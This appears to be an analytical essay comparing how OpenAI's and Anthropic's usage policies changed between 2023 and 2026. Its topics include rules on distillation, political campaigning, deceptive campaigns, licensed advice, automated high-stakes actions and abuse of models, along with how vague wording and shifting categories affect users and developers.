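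Suppose a startup uses an OpenAI model to grade its own chatbot's answers. The policy permits this as evaluation if the startup only wants to know how good the chatbot is, but the startup breaks the rule if it later uses the same grades to train a chatbot meant to replace ChatGPT. A monitor could not distinguish the two cases by looking at the original requests.

OpenAI justifies the clause on safety grounds, arguing that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. But the clause applies to models "intended" as an alternative to or substitute for OpenAI's models or services, so it covers a harmless competitor and omits a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI. The wording fits a commercial purpose better than a safety one, although the two motives are compatible. It is also unclear whether the clause covers a business that trains a small model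 on OpenAI's outputs for its own help desk so that it can stop paying OpenAI.

The same section bans attempts to get around safeguards to extract "protected reasoning", the intermediate reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before an answer and that the company does not fully show to users. A day after the policy took effect, Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also strengthened its technical defenses and that the success rate of such attempts had fallen sharply.

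The approval requirement for intermediaries partly reverses OpenAI's October 2022 decision to let developers launch without waiting for approval. The requirement applies to any service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly. Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's statement, names model routers and AI gateways, which pass customers' requests to models from various developers. Approved partners must maintain safeguards consistent with OpenAI's own, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement. An app that uses a model only for its own features doesn't need approval under this requirement, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes that the rest of the policy still applies.

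A router makes monitoring after launch harder because OpenAI may see thousands of people's requests arriving through one business account, and suspending that account would punish all of them. Prior approval lets the company choose intermediaries that will identify and deal with individual offenders. OpenAI has thus returned to reviewing some customers in advance, mainly those whose own users it cannot easily see and those in national security and law enforcement.

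### Children and high-stakes actions

The universal text put every rule about minors in one list, so a ban on child sexual abuse material appeared beside a ban on promoting unhealthy diets. OpenAI has now split the list into two parts. The first covers sexual abuse and exploitation, and it adds sextortion (blackmailing someone with sexual images). It also has two broad clauses, on "any form of conduct based child sexual abuse" and on other behavior that supports abuse or exploitation. The second covers teenagers' use of the products, including dangerous challenges and age-inappropriate content.

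The split also narrows what OpenAI says it reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. OpenAI previously listed apparent abuse material and "child endangerment," and now lists abuse material and "other child sexual abuse conduct." Read literally, the old phrase could have covered urging children to attempt a dangerous stunt, which the new phrase doesn't cover.

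The item "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" could belong in either part. OpenAI lists it under teenagers' use, where it seems to address a 16-year-old talking to a chatbot. An adult who writes a sexual scene about a child would instead fall under "sexualizing children" in the first part. Anyone counting violations by category would need to know which of the two OpenAI meant.

OpenAI had already begun treating these as separate problems. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for how ChatGPT should respond to users aged 13 to 17. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the following August, ahead of the new policy text, the company began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language. Four days before the new policy took effect, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child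 sexual abuse* announced support for police investigators and a tool for detecting abuse material.

The automation clause's wording changed the most. It grew from 10 words to 38, not counting the list of areas. OpenAI used to prohibit automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review," and the areas included housing, credit and migration. The new clause covers "high-stakes actions," including decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests.

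The difference matters for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Under the old text, a tenant whose agent filed an application for housing aid without anyone reading it could have argued that filling in a form is not a decision. The new text explicitly covers submissions. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, a separate set of rules for its agents, had already covered some such actions, including stock trades.

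But the new clause is also less precise in some ways. The words "such as" turn a closed list of areas into examples, and "other consequential interests" could include a great deal. OpenAI also doesn't say who must carry out the review. It might be enough for the tenant to glance at the form, or the rule might require someone with relevant expertise.

### Did the rules become more specific?

The first prediction was that a developer's rules would name more acts and define more terms as the developer enforced them against more people. OpenAI's public text followed that pattern in February 2023, January 2024 and November 2026. The universal text of October 2025 contradicted it by dropping the guidance for individual services and relying on short, mostly undefined entries, even though OpenAI was by then enforcing its policies against far more users than in 2021.

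This reversal does not refute the prediction. OpenAI's internal guidelines, which outsiders cannot check, may have grown while the public text shrank, as Facebook's did in 2009.

Scale cannot have been the only source of specific rules, because OpenAI named tweet generators as a forbidden product in 2021, before it had a mass audience. Prior approval also produced specific rules. Competition appears to be another source, since the longest new section of the 2026 revision protects OpenAI's models from competitors. Growing enforcement may have contributed to that section, but the spread of distillation explains it more directly.

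OpenAI's pace of revision also differs from Facebook's. OpenAI recorded nine changes in 2021 and 2022 and only five in the almost four years that followed, whereas Meta listed about four versions of its hate speech policy a year. Su and Chan may have found versions that OpenAI did not log, in which case the comparison somewhat overstates how stable OpenAI's policies were.

### Sexual content and the seventh prediction

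OpenAI announced a change to its rules on sexual content involving consenting adults but did not make it. This makes the topic a useful test of whether rules loosen under political or commercial pressure. Most of the relevant rules are in the Model Spec rather than the usage policies.

The first Model Spec, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing the Model Spec*, barred models from responding with content that is "not safe for work." OpenAI relaxed this rule in February 2025. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the new position that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited." According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, erotica moved to a category of "sensitive" content, which a model may produce only in appropriate contexts.

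In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and promised to allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, The Standard reported in *OpenAI to allow mature content on ChatGPT for adult verified users*. He cited a principle of treating adults like adults. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health but now had better tools for that problem. When the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025).

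Others suspected a commercial motive. The headline of O'Brien's (2025) article in *Dating chatbot expert* quotes a specialist who thought that ChatGPT's subscriptions earned too little and that erotic content would bring "quick money." O'Brien also noted that sexual material had attracted users to AI tools since 2022, so OpenAI would be entering an existing market.

The erotica feature missed its December launch date and a second one in early 2026. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* reports that some employees doubted the feature fitted the company's mission, and that investors thought the likely revenue did not justify the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it wanted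 long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment first. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had set no new date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

The usage policies had little to do with any of this. Neither the universal text nor its successor generally bans sexual content between consenting adults. The universal text was already online when Altman made his announcement, so the announcement did not prompt its wording. Someone who read only the usage policies might conclude that ChatGPT would write erotica, but the model's training and the product's settings still limited this.

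The result for the seventh prediction is mixed. OpenAI relaxed its Model Spec, but the available accounts do not identify a new competitor, customer or government that caused the change. The adult feature had a plausible commercial motive and failed partly for commercial reasons. If investors can push a company toward either outcome, "commercial pressure" predicts very little unless one specifies whose money is at stake and what they want.

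### Influence on other platforms

Gao and colleagues inferred that AI companies had modeled their rules on those of online communities. Su and Chan looked for influence in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to Facebook, TikTok and Twitter (now X).

The researchers downloaded 8,516 archived copies of the four companies' usage policies (or community guidelines), privacy policies and terms of service, covering January 2022 to July 2024. After removing duplicates, they divided the remaining 232 documents into three-sentence passages and recorded which of ten values each passage expressed, such as privacy, safety, user choice or accountability. Two people coded a tenth of the passages and agreed closely, and OpenAI's models coded the rest.

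The researchers then counted how often each value appeared in each document on each day, and applied a Granger test. This asks whether earlier values of one series help predict another series, beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. For Twitter's community guidelines the model was:

Twitter guidelines today = b0 + b1 × OpenAI usage policies yesterday + b2 × OpenAI privacy policy yesterday + b3 × OpenAI terms yesterday + b4 × Twitter guidelines yesterday + error

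A b1 reliably different from zero means that changes in OpenAI's usage policies tended to precede changes in Twitter's guidelines. For passages about engagement, meaning users' interaction and participation, b1 was 0.07 and b4 was 0.86. Across the platforms, emphasis on privacy, engagement and accountability generally rose after it rose at OpenAI. Emphasis on user choice tended to fall, and safety showed no consistent pattern. When Su and Chan reversed the test, the platforms' changes mostly did not predict OpenAI's.

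The researchers concluded that OpenAI had a significant influence on the other companies, but acknowledged that regulation, public debate or developments across the industry could have affected all four. The data also contain less information than separate daily observations would, because the researchers repeated the old figures on every day without a change. Twitter's guidelines had only 13 distinct versions in 943 days. The researchers estimated about 200 coefficients for OpenAI's influence, and about ten of those would pass the 5 percent significance threshold by chance alone.

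The results also appear to contain an error. The published figures for Facebook's terms of service are identical to those for TikTok's, including the standard errors, and they contradict the article's text, which describes significant effects on community and accountability at Facebook. At least that part of the analysis needs correction before anyone relies on it.

In March 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' payment details, and Italy banned the service. In April OpenAI revised its privacy policy to say that it could train on personal data and to let users opt out. Facebook, Google and Twitter changed their policies that summer to permit training on users' data, but TikTok had made a similar change in January, before OpenAI did. Su and Chan suggest that high-quality training data was becoming scarce, which would have given each company a reason to make the change without copying the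 others.

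## Anthropic's rules on political content and how categories drift

Anthropic keeps its superseded usage policies online, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. OpenAI's changelog does not allow this. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions, which took effect on September 15, 2023, June 6 and June 26, 2024, September 15, 2025, and November 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company refined its restrictions on political content in each version. Some changes were large. For example, a request for a candidate's campaign leaflet broke the policy in 2024 but no longer does.

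### Three kinds of drift

Category drift happens when a policy category comes to cover different acts, or when an act moves from one category to another. It takes three forms, and Anthropic's texts contain examples of each.

A category's boundary sometimes moves. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed sports betting among the prohibited "illegal or highly regulated goods or services." By June 2024 Anthropic had dropped that item, so lawful sports betting no longer fell within the category.

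An act can also move from one category to another. In 2023 Anthropic banned fake reviews as deceptive content. In June 2024 it listed them under fraud, and its current policy lists them under deceptive campaigns. A hotel owner who requested 50 invented guest reviews would have violated all three versions. But after the latest move, a count of violations by category would show fraud falling and deceptive campaigns rising, even if hotel owners behaved as before.

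Finally, a new category can appear. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced requirements for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval, such as vehicles, industrial presses and devices that give patients drugs.

Companies often describe such changes as clarifications. Anthropic said this of most of its 2026 revisions, much as OpenAI did a few weeks later. Outsiders can check this by writing a fixed set of specific requests and having the same people classify each one under the old and new texts. The classifiers record whether each text permits the request, permits it with conditions or prohibits it, and which category applies. If the results differ, the category has drifted; otherwise, the new wording is a clarification.

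Readers will disagree about some requests even when they apply the same policy, which limits what the test can detect. If two people disagree on 10 of 100 requests under the 2025 policy, a difference of eight requests between the 2025 and 2026 policies could be noise.

In an intermediate case, readers disagreed about a request under the old text but agree that the new one prohibits it. The company may have enforced the stricter reading all along and so see no change, but a customer who relied on the lenient reading can no longer do so. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, adds that once a rule is explicit, a client or in-house lawyers can hold a product team to it.

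Anthropic's rules for the police show why the test should cover several versions. Anthropic said in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that its new language on law enforcement did not change what it allowed or prohibited. The June 2024 text had expressly let police analyze data to locate missing persons. The November 2026 text has no such exception and prohibits tracking people without their consent, including in law enforcement investigations. A police force that wanted Claude to analyze a missing child's phone records could have relied on the exception in 2024, but the request now appears to break the policy because the child cannot consent. The 2025 statement covered only one revision, and a series of revisions can reverse an answer even if each looks minor.

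### From a ban on campaigning to a ban on deception

Anthropic's first political rule, in 2023, barred businesses from "political campaigning or lobbying," which included political advocacy and targeted campaigns to influence elections. The rule did not cover a resident who wanted help with a letter asking a city council member for a bicycle lane.

Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) noted that more than half of the world's population would vote that year. It described the company's work since the previous July on election policies, model testing and accurate voting information. Anthropic later wrote that it had expanded its policies in May 2024 to address influence campaigns, voter targeting, impersonation and election interference.

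The text that took effect on June 6, 2024 applied the political rules to everyone. Anthropic prohibited promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position," as well as lobbying, including direct communication with officials to sway opinion on specific policies. Read literally, these rules covered the resident's letter about the bicycle lane and a student's persuasive essay on the minimum wage.

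Anthropic replaced that text on June 26, but a broad ban remained until September 2025. When Anthropic announced the later change, it said it had considered the ban appropriate because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. Users had since complained that the ban obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic therefore limited the prohibitions to uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters, which meant the student, the resident and the candidate with an honest leaflet could all use Claude.

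Anthropic's tests reflect the reversal. In 2026 the company tested its models on 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and gave "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request. Under the June 2024 rules, that request would have counted as harmful, so a test written then would now mark correct answers as wrong.

Anthropic kept one restriction on honest campaigning in 2025, a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data." Rijo found that Anthropic removed it in November 2026. A campaign can now have Claude write a different letter to every voter, if it obtained the voters' details lawfully and does not mislead them. In 2025 Anthropic said its restrictions were meant to stop "misleading or invasive" activity. The current election rules mostly address misleading activity. They prohibit mass messages that hide their artificial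 origin, impersonation of candidates and officials, false information, disruption of voting, and deception or intimidation to keep people from participating. The general privacy rules still cover some invasive uses of personal data.

Journalists disagreed about whether the change made the policy stricter. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) described Anthropic in its summary line as "tightening its election policy," while Rijo emphasized that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalized targeting. The policy became more detailed about deception and more permissive about targeting, so whether it looks stricter depends on which requests a reader considers.

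OpenAI has kept its ban on political campaigning, which was in place by February 2023. A candidate can therefore use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to write an honest campaign leaflet. Under OpenAI's approach, reviewers don't have to decide whether a campaign is deceptive, but they still have to distinguish campaigning from information. Anthropic's approach permits much more political speech and requires more judgment about each case.

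The contrast is also relevant to the seventh prediction, that rules loosen when political or commercial pressure shifts. Both companies sell similar products and faced the same American elections, but only Anthropic relaxed its rules on campaigning. Anthropic cited requests from users, which is a kind of commercial pressure, but it did not name a competitor or an important customer whose demands had changed.

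### Deceptive campaigns and coordinated behavior

The new section of the 2026 policy, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity," mostly collects older rules. Anthropic said it had already prohibited the conduct in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers both political and commercial deception.

The section prohibits fake personas and news outlets, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to influence the public or officials, and networks of websites that conceal their common source. It also covers building or selling tools for such campaigns. One clause covers the newer technique of planting misleading material where search engines and AI systems will find and repeat it.

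Rijo treats that last clause as a new prohibition. Suppose a mattress maker wants 40 websites that pose as independent reviewers, so that chatbots will recommend its mattresses. Anthropic had already banned fake personas that mislead others about the origin of content, and the 40 invented reviewers seem to fall under that ban. By the test of fixed cases, the clause looks more like a clarification, although few mattress makers would have realized from the old wording that the ban covered their plan.

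Anthropic cited its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as evidence that the section was needed. The report presents cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations. When Anthropic announced the new policy, it summarized some of these cases, in which state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

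These cases establish that such operations exist but not how common they are, since Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. Some figures on frequency come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations in the Claude app specifically concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent of conversations broke the election rules. If the second percentage applies to the whole sample, that is about five conversations:

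250,000 × 0.00002 = 5

An estimate based on five conversations is imprecise. The sample may miss the operations in the misuse report, because a propaganda office abroad would not appear among American users, and a commercial firm might reach Claude through its own software instead of the app. The rate also depends on the policy in force. Under the June 2024 text, any conversation in which someone drafted a campaign speech would have counted as a violation.

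Platforms had faced the same choice between judging messages and judging how people spread them. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) compares 154 policies from 13 platforms by whether each addressed actors, behavior, content, distribution or effects. Behavior, such as spamming or harassment, was the most frequent subject, with content a close second.

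The researchers suggested that platforms concentrate on behavior and content because they can observe both. Platforms often cannot tell who owns an account, and they know even less about whether a post changed anyone's mind. Judgments about falsehood are also contentious. In early 2021, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube banned false information only in special cases, such as when it was likely to cause violence or disrupt an election.

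Facebook introduced a different concept, "coordinated inauthentic behavior," for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who is behind them. If one office runs 200 accounts that pose as 200 unconnected citizens, Facebook can remove them without deciding whether their claims about immigration are true. But real volunteers who post the same slogan on the same morning may look coordinated too.

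The Carnegie Endowment's data come from a single date, February 2021, so they show that platforms relied heavily on rules about behavior but not when they began to. Carnegie also saw the rules change quickly during its research. Facebook updated 21 of its 27 policies in about five months, and Twitter cut its standards by 4,582 words. Most platforms kept no archive of earlier versions, so nobody can easily trace their categories the way Anthropic's archive allows.

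In 2023, Anthropic prohibited "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns." Facebook coined the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior." The term is absent from the June 2024 text, which banned fake personas in a section on misinformation, but it returned in November 2026 as an example of a deceptive campaign. Because the term is distinctive, it is stronger evidence of borrowing from platforms than the similarities that Gao and colleagues found, though Anthropic's drafters could have picked it up from researchers who also used it.

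Anthropic still judges content, however. Its policy has a separate section on disinformation, which prohibits false or misleading information about medicine, health or science, whether or not it is coordinated or likely to cause harm. Anthropic has added detailed rules about behavior to broad rules about content, while the largest platforms in the Carnegie study limited their content rules to special cases.

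### Why counting categories misleads

Rijo reports that Anthropic's universal prohibitions grew from 14 sections to 15 between the 2025 and 2026 texts. The June 2024 text had 12. The section added in 2026 covers deceptive campaigns and contains mostly old prohibitions, so the higher count is a poor measure of how much more the company now forbids.

The list of high-risk uses changed more. Anthropic permits these uses only with safeguards, mainly review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved. Rijo counts seven broad categories in the 2025 text and 11 in its successor, plus six kinds of physical action. Some of the increase comes from splitting categories. In June 2024 Anthropic combined employment with housing and included loans under finance, while the current list treats employment, housing, finance and credit as four separate areas. Public benefits now also have their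 own area, although a decision to cut someone's benefits might have counted before as one "with legal implications."

The new definitions are also narrower and more concrete. The old legal category covered anything "related to legal interpretation," while the new one covers advice on an individual's rights or legal matter and documents prepared for that person to sign or file. It expressly excludes explaining what a law says without applying it to someone's circumstances. Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that wholly favor the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim, because a mistaken payment would not deprive the claimant of anything.

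The 2026 list of high-risk uses omits one category from the 2025 policy, which is easy to miss because the total rose from seven to 11. Rijo notes that the 2025 policy treated automatically generated content published for outside readers as a high-risk use. Publishers had to have a person review the articles and had to disclose the use of AI. Under the 2026 rules, an automated news site no longer needs a human editor, provided it does not deceive its readers.

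The six kinds of physical action are a more substantial addition:

- moving through spaces where people may be present
- applying force that could injure someone
- controlling hazardous energy or materials
- acting on the human body
- controlling safety systems
- running industrial processes

For each of these, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. A factory that lets Claude operate a press has to build these limits into the press or a separate controller. Community standards are of little use as a model here because they govern social media posts, not equipment that can physically injure people.

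### A rule against abusing the model

The most widely reported change in 2026 was much shorter. Anthropic now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models." The rule makes models a new kind of protected party, but Anthropic added it as a single item in an existing section on cruel, abusive and psychologically harmful conduct.

*Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect 'Model Welfare'* (Jackson, 2025) reported an earlier technical step in this direction. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end persistently harmful or abusive conversations in rare, extreme cases. "Model welfare" refers to the possibility that AI systems have interests that people ought to consider. The 2026 rule made it a violation for users to engage in conduct that could already end a conversation.

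Nothing in the platform history is a close precedent. Community standards protect people, and some also protect animals. The Carnegie Endowment mentions a Reddit rule against "breaking the site" with malicious code, but that rule keeps the service working for its users. Anthropic's rule applies even when the abuse affects no other person and leaves the service intact.

The words "sustained" and "needless" make the rule a standard. A user cannot tell from them how many insults count as sustained, or whether a novelist has a good enough reason to rehearse an abusive scene. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the rule addresses extreme and deliberate abuse, not ordinary frustration, criticism, disagreement or legitimate testing. The policy item doesn't list these exceptions, so a user who reads only the policy has to infer them.

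Sood also reported that the main enforcement is ending the conversation and that the policy does not explicitly mention bans for this conduct. But Anthropic can suspend or terminate access for breaking any rule, so the text permits a ban for abusing Claude, even if the company rarely or never intends to impose one.

### Five requests under two texts

The invented requests below show how the test of fixed cases works. Each comes from an ordinary customer, because Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some governments. In the first, the voters willingly gave the campaign their details. In the second, the site publishes the reports under its own name.

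| Request | September 2025 | November 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest letter to each voter, tailored to that person's age and interests | Prohibited as campaign targeting | Permitted | Boundary moved |
| Local sports reports that a site publishes automatically | Permitted with human review and disclosure | Permitted | Boundary moved |
| Two hundred fake accounts posing as voters who support a president | Prohibited under election rules | Prohibited under deceptive campaigns | Act moved |
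| Hours of pointless cruelty toward Claude | No rule | Prohibited | New prohibition |
| A leaflet with a false polling date | Prohibited under election rules | Prohibited under election rules | None |

Three of the five outcomes changed, two becoming more permissive and one stricter. The request for fake accounts changed category but remained prohibited, so four of the five requests changed in some respect. Recording only whether each request was allowed would miss that change, while recording only the categories would make the policy look less stable for users than it was.

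The 60 percent reflects the choice of requests, four of which concern provisions that Anthropic had altered, so it doesn't estimate how much the whole policy changed. A random sample of real conversations would give a very different figure, because most people ask Claude about subjects that neither version of the policy restricts. In the company's own sample, about one conversation in 50,000 broke the election rules. A random sample would show how much the revision affected typical users, but the selected cases are more useful to a campaign manager or a publisher, whose work may depend on a single clause.

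Both kinds of sample should include requests near the boundary. For example, a campaign might infer voters' religion from their shopping records and then ask for tailored letters. In 2025, the targeting ban gave a clear answer to that request. Now the answer depends on how a reader applies the rules on privacy and profiling, so removing one clear rule may have made the policy vaguer for this campaign and simpler for others.

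### Did incidents redraw the categories?

The third prediction was that a developer would move a boundary or add an exception after a widely reported failure, in wording that matched the facts. The section on deceptive campaigns fits part of this prediction. Anthropic linked the section to operations it had described a month earlier, and the clauses on fake accounts and networks of outlets closely match what those operators did. This is the same kind of evidence as in Facebook's napalm case.

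The two cases had different effects, however. Facebook began to allow pictures that it had previously removed. Anthropic had prohibited coordinated inauthentic behavior since 2023 and by its own account already banned what the propaganda offices were doing. The incidents led it to describe and reorganize an existing prohibition, but what it banned stayed roughly the same. Timing is weak evidence here too, because Anthropic says it updates the policy every year, so it would probably have published a new version that autumn anyway.

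In the 2025 revision, Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks, citing risks it had documented in its first threat intelligence report that March. But the 2023 text had already prohibited malware and unauthorized access to computer systems. As with the earlier revision, the company's investigators found misuse, and the company then wrote more detailed rules against acts it already prohibited.

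The changes to what people may do had other causes. Anthropic relaxed its ban on campaigning after users complained that it prevented legitimate work. It added the rules on physical actions as Claude took on longer and more independent tasks, and the rule on abusing models extended an existing product feature. None of these changes followed a widely reported failure of the relevant rule, so the evidence on political content only partly supports the third prediction. Incidents explain much of the new detail in Anthropic's policy but little of the change in what it allows.

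## OpenAI's rule on licensed advice and the cost of vague wording

One 21-word clause in OpenAI's universal policies of October 2025 caused more public confusion than the rest of the document. In that clause, OpenAI barred users from using its services for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license." It gave legal and medical advice as examples, and allowed such advice with "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional."

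Many readers concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. The betting platform Kalshi announced this on X in a post it later deleted. Black Dot Research's *Will ChatGPT stop providing health or legal advice?* (2025) examined a post with more than 2.4 million views that made the same claim. Some people panicked about losing the tool, while others welcomed the supposed ban.

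Specialists also misread the clause. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, told readers of a legal news service that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide any legal or medical advice, omitting the exception. CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, went further in *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, describing diagnosis and drafting legal documents as outside the system's "permitted scope."

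OpenAI said the model's behavior had not changed. *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* quotes Karan Singhal, the company's head of health AI, who called the claims of a ban "not true" and said the policy on such advice was not new. The Decoder pointed out that the changelog recorded only a merger of existing policies. Six weeks later, the law firm KJK still reported a ban in *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025).

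Some of these readers had confused a usage policy with a model specification, a mistake that OpenAI's wording encouraged. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

### Which words caused the confusion

The main problem was the word "provision," which leaves out who gives the advice and who receives it. Suppose a woman describes a rash to ChatGPT and asks what to put on it. She has broken the rule if the clause covers advice from ChatGPT, but not if it covers only advice from users, because she is only asking for advice.

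The earlier versions had been clearer about some things. They appear below with the version now in force.

| Version | Advice covered | Condition for allowing it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tailored legal or financial advice; telling people whether they have a health condition, or how to treat one | Review by a qualified person, for legal and financial advice only |
| A later text, replaced in October 2025 | Tailored legal, medical or financial advice | Review by a qualified professional, and disclosure of the use of AI and its limitations |
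| October 2025 | Tailored advice that requires a license | "Appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional |
| November 2026 | The same, when it comes from an AI tool that someone builds or offers to others | "Appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional |

In the second of these texts, the rule seems to have applied mainly to developers. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) explains that OpenAI had divided its prohibitions into three lists, one for everyone and two for people building on its technology. A developer who quoted the advice rule on OpenAI's forum called it part of the "API usage policy." (The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses the model.) The 2025 merger put the rule in a single list for everyone. Singhal was right that OpenAI had long restricted such advice, but the merger had made it less clear whom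 the restriction was for.

The merger also replaced a specific rule with a broad standard. Whether a professional had reviewed the advice was a yes-or-no question, but "appropriate involvement" might mean approving every answer, checking a sample each month or helping to design the product.

Which advice "requires a license" depends on unsettled law. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the practice of law is often defined simply as what lawyers do. The definition also varies between US states. South Carolina's Supreme Court decided in 2014 that LegalZoom, a website that helps customers fill in legal forms, was not practicing law there. The October text also no longer mentioned financial advice, so readers had to work out which kinds require a license.

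### What the November 2026 text settles

OpenAI now prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without a professional's involvement. This clearly applies to a startup that sells a chatbot to diagnose customers' rashes, but not to the woman with the rash, because she has neither built nor offered a tool.

The revision also permits something that the October 2025 text prohibited. Under the October text, a man with no law license could not use ChatGPT to write individual advice for his neighbors about their immigration cases, because he would be using the service to provide tailored advice. The new clause doesn't cover him because he doesn't build or offer an AI tool, although OpenAI's general ban on illicit services might if his state treats this as unauthorized practice of law.

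A second sentence, which is new, forbids users to "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorization." It resembles a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars AI developers and deployers from falsely suggesting that a system has a health care license, but OpenAI's rule covers every profession. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* had described the California law to clients after the October revision.

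OpenAI did not define "tailored," "requires a license" or "appropriate involvement" in the new text, so the startup knows the rule applies to it but not how much of a doctor's time it has to buy. OpenAI also didn't mention the clause by name in its summary of the November changes, so a developer who read only the summary could miss the revision.

Anthropic is much more specific about advice. Its medical category includes diagnosing a person from their symptoms and adjusting the dose of a drug. A qualified person must review such advice and have the authority to change it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a license where the law requires one. Helping someone understand a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given does not require this review.

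However, Anthropic's exclusions do not expressly mention people who ask about their own symptoms. The word "delivered", used of advice to an individual, suggests that the requirement applies to those who serve others, but OpenAI's shorter text is now clearer on this point.

### Why companies write vaguely

Lawyers who commented on the October clause mostly saw it as protection against liability. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Baker Donelson also read the revision as an attempt to limit liability. Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, agreed that nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice, but objected to the company moving the blame for bad answers onto its customers.

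Davis said a malpractice claim generally requires some kind of agreement to give advice, and OpenAI denies in its terms that there is one. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches AI policy, added that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company could countersue the user for breaking its terms. Broad wording helps OpenAI do this because it puts more users in breach. But Roberts doubted that the wording would be a sufficient defense, and OpenAI did not answer questions about its intent.

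The November revision weakens the liability explanation, because after it OpenAI could no longer argue that someone who relied on ChatGPT in their own case had violated this clause. OpenAI did keep other protections, including a statement in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

Vague wording also gives OpenAI discretion. The phrase "appropriate involvement" lets it suspend a reckless medical app whose developer pays a doctor to glance at a few answers a year, while leaving a careful app alone. But OpenAI has less need for that discretion because it separately reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people.

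Unforeseen cases are a better reason for vague wording. OpenAI says people use its systems "in new ways every day," and no drafter could list every licensed occupation in every country. The phrase "requires a license" covers a new profession once a legislature starts to license it. This suits a company with customers under hundreds of licensing regimes, although each customer has to find out what the local law is. The argument is weaker for "appropriate involvement," which OpenAI could define now and revise later, since it can change a web page much faster than a legislature can change a statute.

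Companies may also fear that precise rules are easier to evade. OpenAI's 2023 text prohibited "telling someone that they have or do not have a certain health condition." A developer could try to get around this by having an app say that a customer's symptoms closely match those of shingles. "Tailored advice" is harder to avoid by rephrasing. This concern applies mainly to people looking for a loophole, and a company can deal with some of them by giving its reviewers more detail than it gives the public.

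### The costs to users, developers and reviewers

The vague wording hurt ordinary users first, since some believed they had lost a source of help. Roberts expected the clause to hurt mainly people who represent themselves in court. He thought they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice, under terms that the company might later use against them.

In the forum thread *API usage policy*, a developer had built an app in which an OpenAI model acted as "an expert longevity doctor," and wanted to charge for it. OpenAI's policy at the time required a qualified professional to review tailored medical advice. The developer could not see how anyone would review private messages as the model produced them, and other forum members could only suggest writing to OpenAI's lawyers.

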